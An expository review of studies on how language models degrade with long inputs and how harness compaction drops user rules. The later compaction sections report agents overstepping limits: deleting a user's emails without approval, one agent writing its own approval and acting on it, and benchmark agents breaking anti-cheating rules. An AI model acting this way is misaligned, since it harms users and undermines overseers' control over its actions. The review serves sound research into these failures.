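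| Task | Score without padding | Essays between | Blank space between | Blank space before | Masked padding between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96–97% | −85 | −48 | −20 | −50 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12 | −7 | −7 | −20 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24 | −20 | −19 | −21 |
| HumanEval | 57% | −48 | −32 | −18 | −50 |

Llama's advertised window is 128,000 tokens, so all these inputs were far below its limit. Much of the loss also came early. With essays as padding, 59 of the 85 points lost on adding variables were already lost at 7,500 tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the other small model in the study, also got worse on every task in every condition, but its limit is 32,000 tokens, so inputs of 30,000 tokens nearly filled its window.

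In one example, the model retrieved the information it needed but failed to use it. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 tokens of blank space before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 was 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't work out x3.

The title's claim that length alone causes the harm needs some qualification. The models recited the evidence and solved the problem in separate requests, so a model that recited the evidence correctly may not have retrieved it while solving the problem. Recitation also wasn't always perfect. Mistral's recitation rate on MMLU was 29 points lower at 30,000 tokens than without padding.

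Each of the two strictest controls leaves one possible cause of the harm in place. Masking the padding gives it no attention weight, so it can't dilute attention to the evidence, but the question is still 30,000 positions from the evidence. Putting blank space before the evidence removes that distance, but the model still attends to the blank tokens. Masking padding placed before the evidence would remove both causes. Llama's calculation would then be nearly the same as for the short input, because rotary scores depend only on relative distance. So the harm attributed to length probably comes from distance, attention to the padding, or both.

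Llama's scores on GSM8K and HumanEval fell more with masked padding than with blank space, although masking should do less harm. Training is unlikely to have included a 30,000-position gap with nothing in it, so the masked input may have been more unfamiliar than the blank one.

Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still added variables perfectly and lost 1 point on MMLU, 3 on HumanEval and 7 on GSM8K. Google's Gemini 2.0 lost 4 points on MMLU and 2 on HumanEval but gained 6 on GSM8K. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so GPT-4o's 3-point loss on it amounts to five problems and could easily be due to chance. This section omits the results for Claude because the paper gives identical figures for two different tasks and names one version of the model in the text and another in the table.

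Their remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then to send only that evidence and the question in a new, short request. On GSM8K problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain may come from working in two steps, since the method also raised accuracy without any padding, from 70.6% to 76.2%. For GPT-4o on RULER, it added up to 4 points, but nothing on one of the two tasks at 128,000 tokens.

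The method depends on the recitation in the first step. If the recitation omits a clause, the second request won't include it, and the model may answer confidently from what is left. Du and colleagues didn't report RULER results for the open-weight models because retrieval failures directly lowered those models' scores.

### Padding a prompt to 790,000 tokens

A newer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own notes and wanted to rule out long prompts as the cause of the failures they saw. They used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from a few before-and-after grids and applies it to a new one. They padded the prompt with other puzzles, with or without solutions, and ran each condition ten times on 50 test problems.

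| Model | Padding | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Unsolved puzzles | 44.2% at 99,000 tokens | 42.0% at 790,000 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Unsolved puzzles | 28.2% at 99,000 | 24.6% at 790,000 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved puzzles | 61.0% at 251,000 | 59.2% at 733,000 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved puzzles | 43.4% at 251,000 | 41.2% at 733,000 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Solved puzzles | 87.6% at 251,000 | 86.0% at 733,000 | −1.6 |

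All five scores fell with the longer prompt, though none of the changes is statistically significant on its own. For GPT-5.5 with unsolved puzzles, the spread between runs gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 1. If we treat the five comparisons as independent and weight them by precision, the average is a loss of about 2.2 points with a standard error of 0.7, which suggests a real but small decline. With solved puzzles, the longer prompt also contained three times as many worked examples, which could have offset some of the harm from its length.

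The larger gap in this evidence is below 99,000 tokens, because the experiment has no unpadded condition. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 38.6% for GPT-5.4 on this kind of puzzle with no stored memory, about 10 points above its score with 99,000 tokens of padding. The paper doesn't state that the two experiments used the same settings, so something other than padding may explain the difference. If the settings did match, most of the loss occurred within the first 99,000 tokens of padding.

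### Why the results differ

The two padding experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different lengths. Du and colleagues compared prompts without padding to prompts with up to 30,000 tokens of it, while the shortest prompt in the newer experiment had 99,000 tokens. A model that loses accuracy over the first few tens of thousands of tokens and then levels off would produce both results. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 behaves this way, but running the same puzzles with no padding and at 10,000 and 30,000 tokens would show whether it does.

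Better models probably account for part of the difference. Even in 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost far less accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter Llama did, and developers have since trained models on more long material. Newer models also usually reason at length before they answer. A model that restates the puzzle in its reasoning moves the evidence close to the answer, much as Du and colleagues' remedy does. In their MMLU prompt, however, they told the model to give only the number of the correct option.

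The task and the padding also differ. Each puzzle is self-contained, so once the model has identified the right one, it needs nothing else from the prompt. A question about a contract may depend on five clauses in five places. The padding was well-formed puzzles in the same format as the test problem, which is ordinary content compared with 30,000 tokens of blank space. Similar puzzles could still have been strong distractors, so the small decline is impressive in that respect. The result supports using long prompts for self-contained problems with newer models, but it is much weaker support for using them on tasks that combine scattered evidence.

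### Scores for newer models

GraphWalks is closer to that second kind of task. Agentpedia, a website that summarises model releases, reports F1 scores from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the document published with a model. These scores are out of 100 and penalise both missing nodes and wrongly included ones.

| Model and task | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, searching outward | 91.1 | 79.4 |
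| Claude Opus 4.8, searching outward | 85.9 | 68.1 |

jc-aiwiki, another secondary site, gives the same figures at a million tokens and adds that the Mythos 5 results are averages of five trials at the highest reasoning effort. Both models' shortfall from a perfect score grew about 2.3 times as the input grew fourfold. Mythos 5 is better at both lengths, but it doesn't resist the longer input any better in proportion.

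Because the network grows with the input, these declines don't show the effect of length alone. A second GraphWalks task helps a little in separating length from network size. It asks only for a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on it at a million tokens. The model could therefore still find links in an input that long with few errors. Its score fell much more when it had to chain many such steps, which fits Du and colleagues' distinction between finding evidence and using it.

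These scores are for models older than Fable 5.2, and they don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on 14 benchmarks, in areas such as coding, robotics and chart reading, but none is a dedicated long-context test. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks the model first on an index that combines nine evaluations. A model could score high overall whether its performance drops steeply on long inputs or not at all.

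Anthropic also makes a broader claim about an earlier model, Fable 5. According to the company, it can keep to a job that runs to millions of tokens, and its results get better when it can consult notes it has written. A task that long must span several context windows, so success depends partly on the notes and the harness and doesn't show how well the model uses a single full window.

The large losses seen in 2025 on short, self-contained problems therefore look like a poor guide to the best models of 2026, at least past 100,000 tokens. The finding that length hurts some tasks more than others holds up better. Within a single window, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on tasks with one step and 79.4 on tasks with many.

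## Whether performance falls suddenly or gradually

Testing a model at only two lengths can't show whether its accuracy falls suddenly or gradually, as the invented scores for Models A and B illustrated. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares the accuracy of 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Between those lengths, accuracy falls by amounts ranging from 3.2 points for GLM-4.7 to 28.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

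In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on a broad set of tasks at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. GLM-4.7 lost little in the two-length comparison, but its combined score in *ATLAS* fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000.

### Evidence for a sharp threshold

Wang, Min and Zou make the most detailed claim of a sharp threshold in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (January 2026). They gave 1,000 reading-comprehension questions to Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with a context window of 131,072 tokens. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by F1, which here measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer.

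| Input length (share of window) | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 0.565 |
| 40–50% | 0.429 |
| 50–95% | 0.278 |

F1 fell from 0.556 at 40% of the context window to 0.302 at 50%, a drop of about 46% over some 13,000 tokens. Length and score were only weakly correlated below that band (−0.12) and above it (−0.08), and neither correlation was statistically significant. Five detection methods put the threshold between 41.8% and 45% of the window.

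Other results make such a threshold plausible. The RoPE code model that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested failed at least this abruptly just past its training length. Newer and larger models may have thresholds of another kind. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier test, IFScale, in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included almost all the words up to a critical number and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly.

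Wang and colleagues define a cliff as a fall of more than 30% over one increment of length, after which the score stays below half its earlier level. Their result barely meets the second condition, since 0.278 is 49% of 0.565. The definition also doesn't fix the size of the increment, so a steady decline can meet the first condition if the increment is large enough. Model A's score, for example, falls from 80% to 50% between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, a relative drop of 37.5%.

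### Problems with the Qwen2.5-7B study

Wang and colleagues used every text at its natural length, because padding or cutting a text can change the result. But this means each length has different questions. Half the questions came from SQuAD, which asks about short passages, and half from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories. Nearly all the texts beyond 20% of the window were from NarrativeQA, so the change of dataset can't explain a drop between 40% and 50%. But the stories of 52,000 tokens and their questions differ from those at 65,000. NarrativeQA contains both books and film scripts, so the kind of text may also change with length.

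The lengths are also in doubt. The paper gives the average SQuAD passage as about 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the window, yet it places the SQuAD items at 5% to 10% of the window. Both figures can't be right for passages at their natural length.

Before looking for the threshold, the team discarded every score of exactly 0 or 1. An answer scored 1 whenever it contained the reference answer, so this step removed plainly right answers as well as plainly wrong ones. The F1 of the remaining partial matches depends heavily on wording, because every word that isn't in the reference lowers it, so a model whose answers only became wordier past 50,000 tokens could show a large fall in F1.

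Four of the five detection methods looked for a peak only between 30% and 60% of the window, and the fifth only between 35% and 55%, so none could have found a threshold at 20% or 80%. The four also share the same filtering rules, as the paper acknowledges, so their agreement is much weaker support than agreement among independent methods would be.

The reported effect size, 8.2 standard deviations, is not credible for individual questions. Scores below the threshold range only from 0.512 to 0.598, which is far too narrow for single answers, so they are presumably moving averages. Averaging inflates the effect size by removing most of the variation.

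Even so, 0.565 and 0.278 are far apart, and something probably did change as the texts got longer. The study doesn't establish that length caused the change or that it happened suddenly. Staying below 40% of the window, as the study advises, is a reasonable precaution for this model on this task, but results from one 7-billion-parameter model don't support a general rule.

### The rotary explanation

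Wang and colleagues partly blame rotary position encoding (RoPE). They assume a rotation speed of 1/10,000 of a radian per token, which gives a full turn every 62,832 tokens, or about 49% of a 128,000-token window. They treat this as a prediction close to the observed 43%.

But the paper's own formula gives a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 of a full turn. That is about 25,000 to 31,000 tokens, or 19% to 24% of the window, which is far from the observed threshold.

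The assumed speed is also wrong for this model. It corresponds to a base of about 10,000, as in Meta's early LLaMA models, but Alibaba's published configuration for Qwen2.5-7B sets the base at 1 million. At that base, with 128 numbers per head, the slowest pair takes about 5 million tokens to complete a turn, nearly 40 times the window. Completing a turn is also not a problem in itself, since the fast pairs do so many times in every training sequence.

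The model's native length is a better starting point. Alibaba trained it on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and uses YaRN, the stretching method, to reach 131,072. Wang and colleagues don't report whether they used YaRN. Without it, unfamiliar angles would begin at 25% of the window, and with it, the model would use stretched positions. Neither setting implies a break at 43%.

They attribute the gap between 49% and 43% to attention spreading out or to a limit on how much information the model can carry, but they measured neither. Their theory takes the lowest of three limits, and two of those limits have no independent estimate, so the theory could fit almost any threshold.

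### Translation with up to a million tokens of examples

*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, February 2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by testing two models on the same sentences at every prompt length. The models translated into and out of Javanese and Sundanese, while the examples in the prompt were repeatedly doubled from 128 tokens to about a million. One is a Qwen2.5 model and the other is Nemotron, NVIDIA's version of Llama 3.1. Both have about 8 billion parameters and are advertised with million-token windows. The scores were graded measures of translation quality, averaged over five runs at most lengths.

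Adding examples improved translation at first, with most of the gain coming within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Quality fell somewhere between half the context window and the full window. Qwen dropped steeply at the longest settings, particularly when the examples were sentences paired with their translations, and some of its scores were near or below those with no examples. Nemotron generally declined more gently. Qwen's answers also became much longer near the limit, so part of its drop may come from a specific breakdown, such as failing to stop, rather than from worse translation throughout.

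The steepness of these drops is hard to judge because the last two settings are half a million tokens apart. If a model lost quality at a constant rate per token, half of the total loss would fall within the last doubling. On a chart that gives each doubling the same width, this steady decline would look like a sudden drop.

The contrast between the two models is more informative because Salim and colleagues tested both at the same lengths on the same sentences. It suggests that a steep drop near the limit depends on the model and prompt, and that a million-token input doesn't always cause one.

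### How small losses add up

A gradual cause can also produce a steep fall when a task has many steps. If a task of n steps succeeds only when every step does, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
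| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 97% | 74% | 5% |

Suppose that a longer input slowly reduces a model's accuracy per step from 99.9% to 97%. A tester who checked single steps might ignore the loss of under three points, but a user with a 100-step task would go from usually succeeding to almost always failing. This would happen without any sudden drop in accuracy per step, and the same model would still complete most 10-step tasks.

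At 99.9% accuracy per step, a task can have about 690 steps before its chance of success falls to one half, but at 97% it can have only about 23. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) relies on this relationship. Its method breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces so that the model makes fewer errors on each one.

Real errors are not independent, though. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* treats a badly formatted answer as a sign that the reasoning behind it may also be wrong. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because they stay in the history that the model reads before its next step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. A manual review of failed agent runs found something similar in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on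 ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These are rough estimates, since identifying the step that went wrong is often a matter of judgement.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful but unconfirmed baseline assumption. It also describes an alternative in which runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen. Average performance over many runs could then decline smoothly with task length even though each failed run broke down suddenly.

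### A steep curve with no threshold

In an October 2026 study, Kutomanov measured a collapse of this kind in detail. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a meaningless list of common nouns and a set of replacement rules, such as writing "stone" for every "lake", and asked it to copy the list with the replacements made. The lists ran from 20 to 10,240 words, with 1 to 256 rules. A program checked all 642,430 words that needed replacing across 2,958 requests.

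A wrong replacement counted as an ordinary error. A request counted as a collapse if the model skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early, so that the rest of the answer no longer matched the list. About a third of requests (995) collapsed.

The odds of collapse (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) grew in proportion to the list's length raised to the power 3.5. Each doubling of the length therefore multiplied the odds by about 11. If the risk is 2% at one length, the formula gives the following risks at other lengths.

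| Length of list | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.2% |
| Same | 2% |
| Double | 19% |
| Four times | 72% |
| Eight times | 97% |

The formula has no special length at which the model's behaviour changes, but someone who tested only at the starting length and at four times that length would probably report a sudden drop in performance between them.

Doubling the length of the list more than doubles the chance that the model loses its place. A small, constant risk per line would only about double it, so the risk per line must rise, either as the answer gets longer or because the whole list is longer. Kutomanov looked at where the collapses happened and found that they depended on how far the answer had got. After accounting for that, the total length of the list narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

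The length at which collapse becomes likely also depends on the content. By the fitted formula, the risk of collapse reaches 50% at about 3,900 words when one in 16 of the distinct words in the list has a replacement rule, but at about 190 words when all of them do. The number of rules made no difference once length and the share of replaced words were held constant. A length limit measured on one kind of material could therefore be far too high for another.

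These results come from one old, small model on a very artificial task. Input and output grew together because the answer repeats the list. Even the longest requests used less than a fifth of the 128,000-token window, so the study is better evidence about long answers than about long inputs. Its exponent of 3.5 may not apply to any other model, but the study shows how a smooth rise in risk can look like a threshold.

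### Whether the scoring creates the jump

A similar dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the argument, the probability of a correct answer may rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists accuracy and exact match as scores that jump, and token probability as a measure that changes smoothly.

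The arithmetic is the same as for a task with many steps. If an answer has 20 tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, a drop in per-token accuracy from 99% to 95% lowers the score from 82% to 36%.

The ceiling on accuracy can also hide the start of a decline. Suppose that the logarithm of the odds of a right answer starts at 8 and falls by 2 for each extra 50,000 tokens. Accuracy then goes from 99.97% to 99.8%, 98%, 88%, 50% and 12%. Most testers would call the first three results flat and see a sudden fall after them, although the log-odds fell at a constant rate throughout.

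All-or-nothing scoring can create an apparent jump in performance, but later work has found jumps that don't depend on the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of multiple-choice exam questions using the probability that models gave to the right option. Performance still began to improve only once the models' training loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes sharp transitions in how models learn facts. These transitions also appear in validation loss, a continuous measure. This evidence is about training and model size, so only the argument about scoring applies directly to input length.

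All-or-nothing scoring explains some drops on long inputs better than others. Wang and colleagues used F1 and Salim and colleagues used graded translation scores, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused their drops. In the ATLAS tests, performance fell fastest on retrieval and question answering, which give credit only for a complete answer. But the coding tasks are also all-or-nothing, and most models lost much less on those. Learning from examples is scored the same way, and GPT-5.2 got 98 out of 100 on it over lengths up to a million tokens, while its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 when the tests beyond 128,000 tokens were included.

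A jump that comes from the scoring still matters, because a user who needs all 100 steps to be right goes from 90% success to 5%. A graded score can warn an operator earlier, while the losses are still small.

### Switches in the software

If a single extra token abruptly changes the outcome, the cause is most likely the software around the model. This software starts refusing, truncating or compacting input at a set token count. It can also change how far it stretches token positions, or send a request to a differently configured server, as happened by mistake at Anthropic in 2025.

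Such a switch may explain part of the ATLAS results. When an input was longer than a model's advertised window, Huang and colleagues' test software cut out the middle. They warn that drops beyond 128,000 tokens therefore mix real weakness with context overflow. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, a loss of 18%. If its window was 200,000 tokens, the software removed more than a fifth of each 256,000-token input, which could account for a loss of that size. GLM-4.7's 77% loss would be harder to explain this way if its window was similar, because both models took the same tests.

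GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no such sharp drop. Each lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and one million tokens. This is good evidence that a sharp drop is not inevitable in strong models, although an average over many tasks could hide a sharp drop on one task.

Operators can usually tell from their logs when a software switch has caused a drop in performance. The drop comes at the same token count whatever the task, and it moves when someone changes the setting. The number of tokens that reach the model also no longer matches the number sent.

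### Measurements that would separate the explanations

To tell these causes apart, a tester would need to ask the same questions at many closely spaced lengths, with graded scores and several runs of each. If the drop in the Qwen2.5-7B result disappeared when the questions stayed the same, the mix of texts probably caused it. The tester would have to pad the inputs, and using at least two kinds of padding would be sensible because the type affects scores.

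Graded scores for each step would test the compounding explanation, which predicts that accuracy per step declines smoothly as inputs get longer, while success on the whole task collapses. The explanation also predicts that tasks with fewer steps keep succeeding at longer input lengths. If the model itself had a sharp threshold at some input length, scores for single steps would drop suddenly there too.

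In the Qwen2.5-7B study, mean F1 between 40% and 50% of the context window was 0.429, exactly halfway between the values at the two ends of that range. F1 could have fallen steadily across the range or dropped suddenly in the middle. The same average could also come from a mixture in which half the answers were as good as those at 40% and half were as poor as those at 50%. Repeated runs would show whether there was such a mixture.

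Existing studies of large models each use part of this design. Zhang and colleagues repeated the same puzzles, but at only two lengths for each kind of padding. Salim and colleagues used the same sentences, graded scores and repeated runs, but doubled the length at each step. Wang and colleagues tested closely spaced lengths but used different questions at each.

A laboratory could afford the full experiment. Asking 100 questions at 13 lengths from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens, ten times each, would take 13,000 requests and about 730 million input tokens. Huang and colleagues' full set of tests takes about 1.7 billion per model.

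## Experiments on condensing an overflowing history

A model that handles long inputs well can still lose information when its harness compacts the conversation, because the model doesn't see what the summary leaves out. Most agent systems now rely on compaction in long sessions, and in 2026 several teams measured its drawbacks. Some tested whether an agent could still finish its task after compaction, and others tested whether it still had the user's rules for the task. The results of these two kinds of test often differed.

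### The compaction cycle

A harness usually compacts the history when it reaches a set share of the context window. *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing tool Inspect, gives a default share of 0.9, or 900,000 tokens in a million-token window. Other systems use a fixed token count. The default in Anthropic's *Compaction* is 150,000 tokens, or 15% of a million-token window.

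The summary's contents depend partly on the prompt used to generate it. Anthropic's default prompt is a request for anything helpful, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but it doesn't mention rules. The prompt in the coding agent Pi has a section for constraints and preferences. Anthropic's interface then drops everything before the summary and continues from there, although a developer can pause it at that point and restore chosen messages.

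When the shortened history fills up, the harness compacts it again. *RECAP* (2026) describes the new summary as covering the previous summary and whatever has happened since. Suppose the first summary in the coding session described earlier omits the user's request to ask before deleting files. Even a highly capable model can't restore the request from that summary when it writes the second one. The request comes back only if the user repeats it, the agent has restated it in recent work, or the agent re-reads a file that contains it.

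Small risks of omission therefore add up. A rule with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Training doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. *RECAP* notes that when developers reward an agent for completing tasks, its summaries get only indirect feedback. A summary that drops a rule can still earn the full reward if the score doesn't depend on that rule.

### The inbox test

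Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a test inbox of 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens, after an agent deleted a user's emails in February 2026 (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026). Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The user in the test asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, using Pi's prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

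| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The team produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 histories with five different phrases, so they are less informative than sessions from 100 separate histories would be. Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, which accounts for 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it remained (8%). The team ran no equally long sessions without compaction, so the test can't show how many deletions would have happened anyway.

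Restating the rule helped, but it didn't stop every deletion. In one failure, the agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. An agent may therefore break a rule even when a perfect summary keeps that rule in its context.

### How often a constraint survives

The same team then measured retention more widely by inserting 15 constraints, one at a time, into 50 histories from each of three sources: ordinary chats, tool-using agents and long research sessions. Most of the histories were about 100,000 tokens long. In the standard version, the constraint appeared once, in the first user message, and began "For the rest of this session". GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 examples in a blind check.

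On average, 17% of the constraints survived across very different methods. Two of these methods write no summary. One keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes tokens it scores as unimportant, and both lost almost every constraint. The table gives the results for the methods that write summaries.

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
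| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

The open-weight models average 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The chat results are low partly because the team built each history by joining about 128 separate conversations, so the subject changes more often than in nearly all real sessions. The open-weight models also had to cover all of these conversations in roughly 400 to 600 tokens.

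Retention fell as histories grew longer. In the tool-use set, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens, compared with at most 36% for the open-weight models at 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so a longer history left less room for each item.

Constraints were also retained more often when they appeared later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, retention in the tool-use set was 36% for a constraint in the first user message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last. With histories half as long, the figures were 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that constraints survive better when they are close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. If so, rules stated at the start of a session, as is common, are the most likely to be lost.

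Users can make a constraint a little more likely to be retained by how they word it. For the same model and prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%, and saying that the rule applied for the rest of the session raised it to 36%. Doing both raised it to 37%. In a separate test on the chat histories, repeating a constraint also helped. Most of the gain came within ten repetitions, and going beyond 30 added little.

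To see how these losses affected behaviour, the team let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to requests that tested six of the constraints. It complied 73% of the time with the full history and 32% of the time after compaction. It complied 28% of the time with a full history that had never contained the constraint, so compaction had removed nearly all of the constraint's effect. When the team added the constraint after the summary, compliance was almost 100%. The lower rate with the full history suggests that a long input can weaken a rule that is still in it.

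Losing the text of a constraint doesn't always change what a model does. The team also studied 126 constraints that people wrote in real GitHub issues, and no condensing method kept more than 28.6% of them. But even after a method that kept under 1% of them, the model chose a compliant action over a non-compliant one 80% of the time. Some of these constraints probably ask for what the model would have done anyway.

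### Whether the missing rule causes the violation

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests the cause more directly. Each session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work follows, and then the user asks for something that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Seven models made the same final request-by-request choices with the full history, with a compacted history and with no rule at all.

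With the full history, no model broke the rule it was given. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When models were given no rule, they did what the rule would have prohibited in 47% of sessions.

Chen then separated the compacted sessions by whether the rule remained in the summary. In five of the models, the violation rate was 0% in the 90 sessions where it remained and 38% in the 315 where it didn't. With a simpler keyword check on all seven models, the violation rate for sessions missing the rule was 43%, close to the 47% for agents that had never been given a rule.

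Such a comparison could mislead if rules tended to survive in easier sessions, so Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and 0% of the time when the rule was restored to the same summary. It also never broke the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. This is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations, though 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out separate effects of length in much longer sessions.

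Rule-breaking depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from 15 sessions, but the gap is large. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make a previously reliable agent break rules.

Shorter summaries also lost more rules. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, rule survival dropped from 88% to 23% and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction had a similar effect, and violations reached 78% after four rounds. Text from outside the conversation, such as a document the agent reads, can also influence which rules a summary keeps.

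Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing personal data. General safety tests may therefore miss the problem, because they mostly check behaviour that the model learned in training and that a bad summary can't remove.

### Task scores and lost rules in long runs

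These experiments used prepared histories and a single decisive request. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) instead let agents work for hours and compact their own histories. The agents reproduced machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilt command-line programs from their documentation (ProgramBench) or trained small language models (PostTrainBench). The team varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

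Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Each setting had only two runs per task, on three papers and two programs, so the comparison could miss a modest loss in the stronger models. The thresholds also stayed below 40% of those models' windows.

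No other method clearly beat an ordinary summary written by the agent's own model. Saving the complete history to a file, where the agent could look things up, gave no clear benefit. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to write the summaries made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's performance but cut GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43.

The rules fared much worse than the scores. ProgramBench forbids agents to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit work that derives from the original or wraps it. These rules appear only in the first message, which the harness replaced along with the rest of the history. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

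| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The steady rise in the average probably overstates how fast any one model loses rules. At the lowest threshold, Claude compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 15 times, and GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times. The later averages therefore come mostly from the two OpenAI models, whose summaries were already missing more than one rule on average at the first compaction.

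It is less clear that the missing rules led to cheating. Salle and colleagues report in the main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain when it started. Their appendix supports this for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. But the OpenAI models usually broke rules only after compaction. GPT-5.4 broke a rule before then in only one of its 11 violating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in none of its 10.

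That order doesn't show that compaction was to blame, because these models' summaries were missing most of the rules most of the time. A better comparison is between missing and retained rules after each summary, leaving out runs that had already cheated. Before the next compaction, agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a retained rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). The rate was twice as high for missing rules, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

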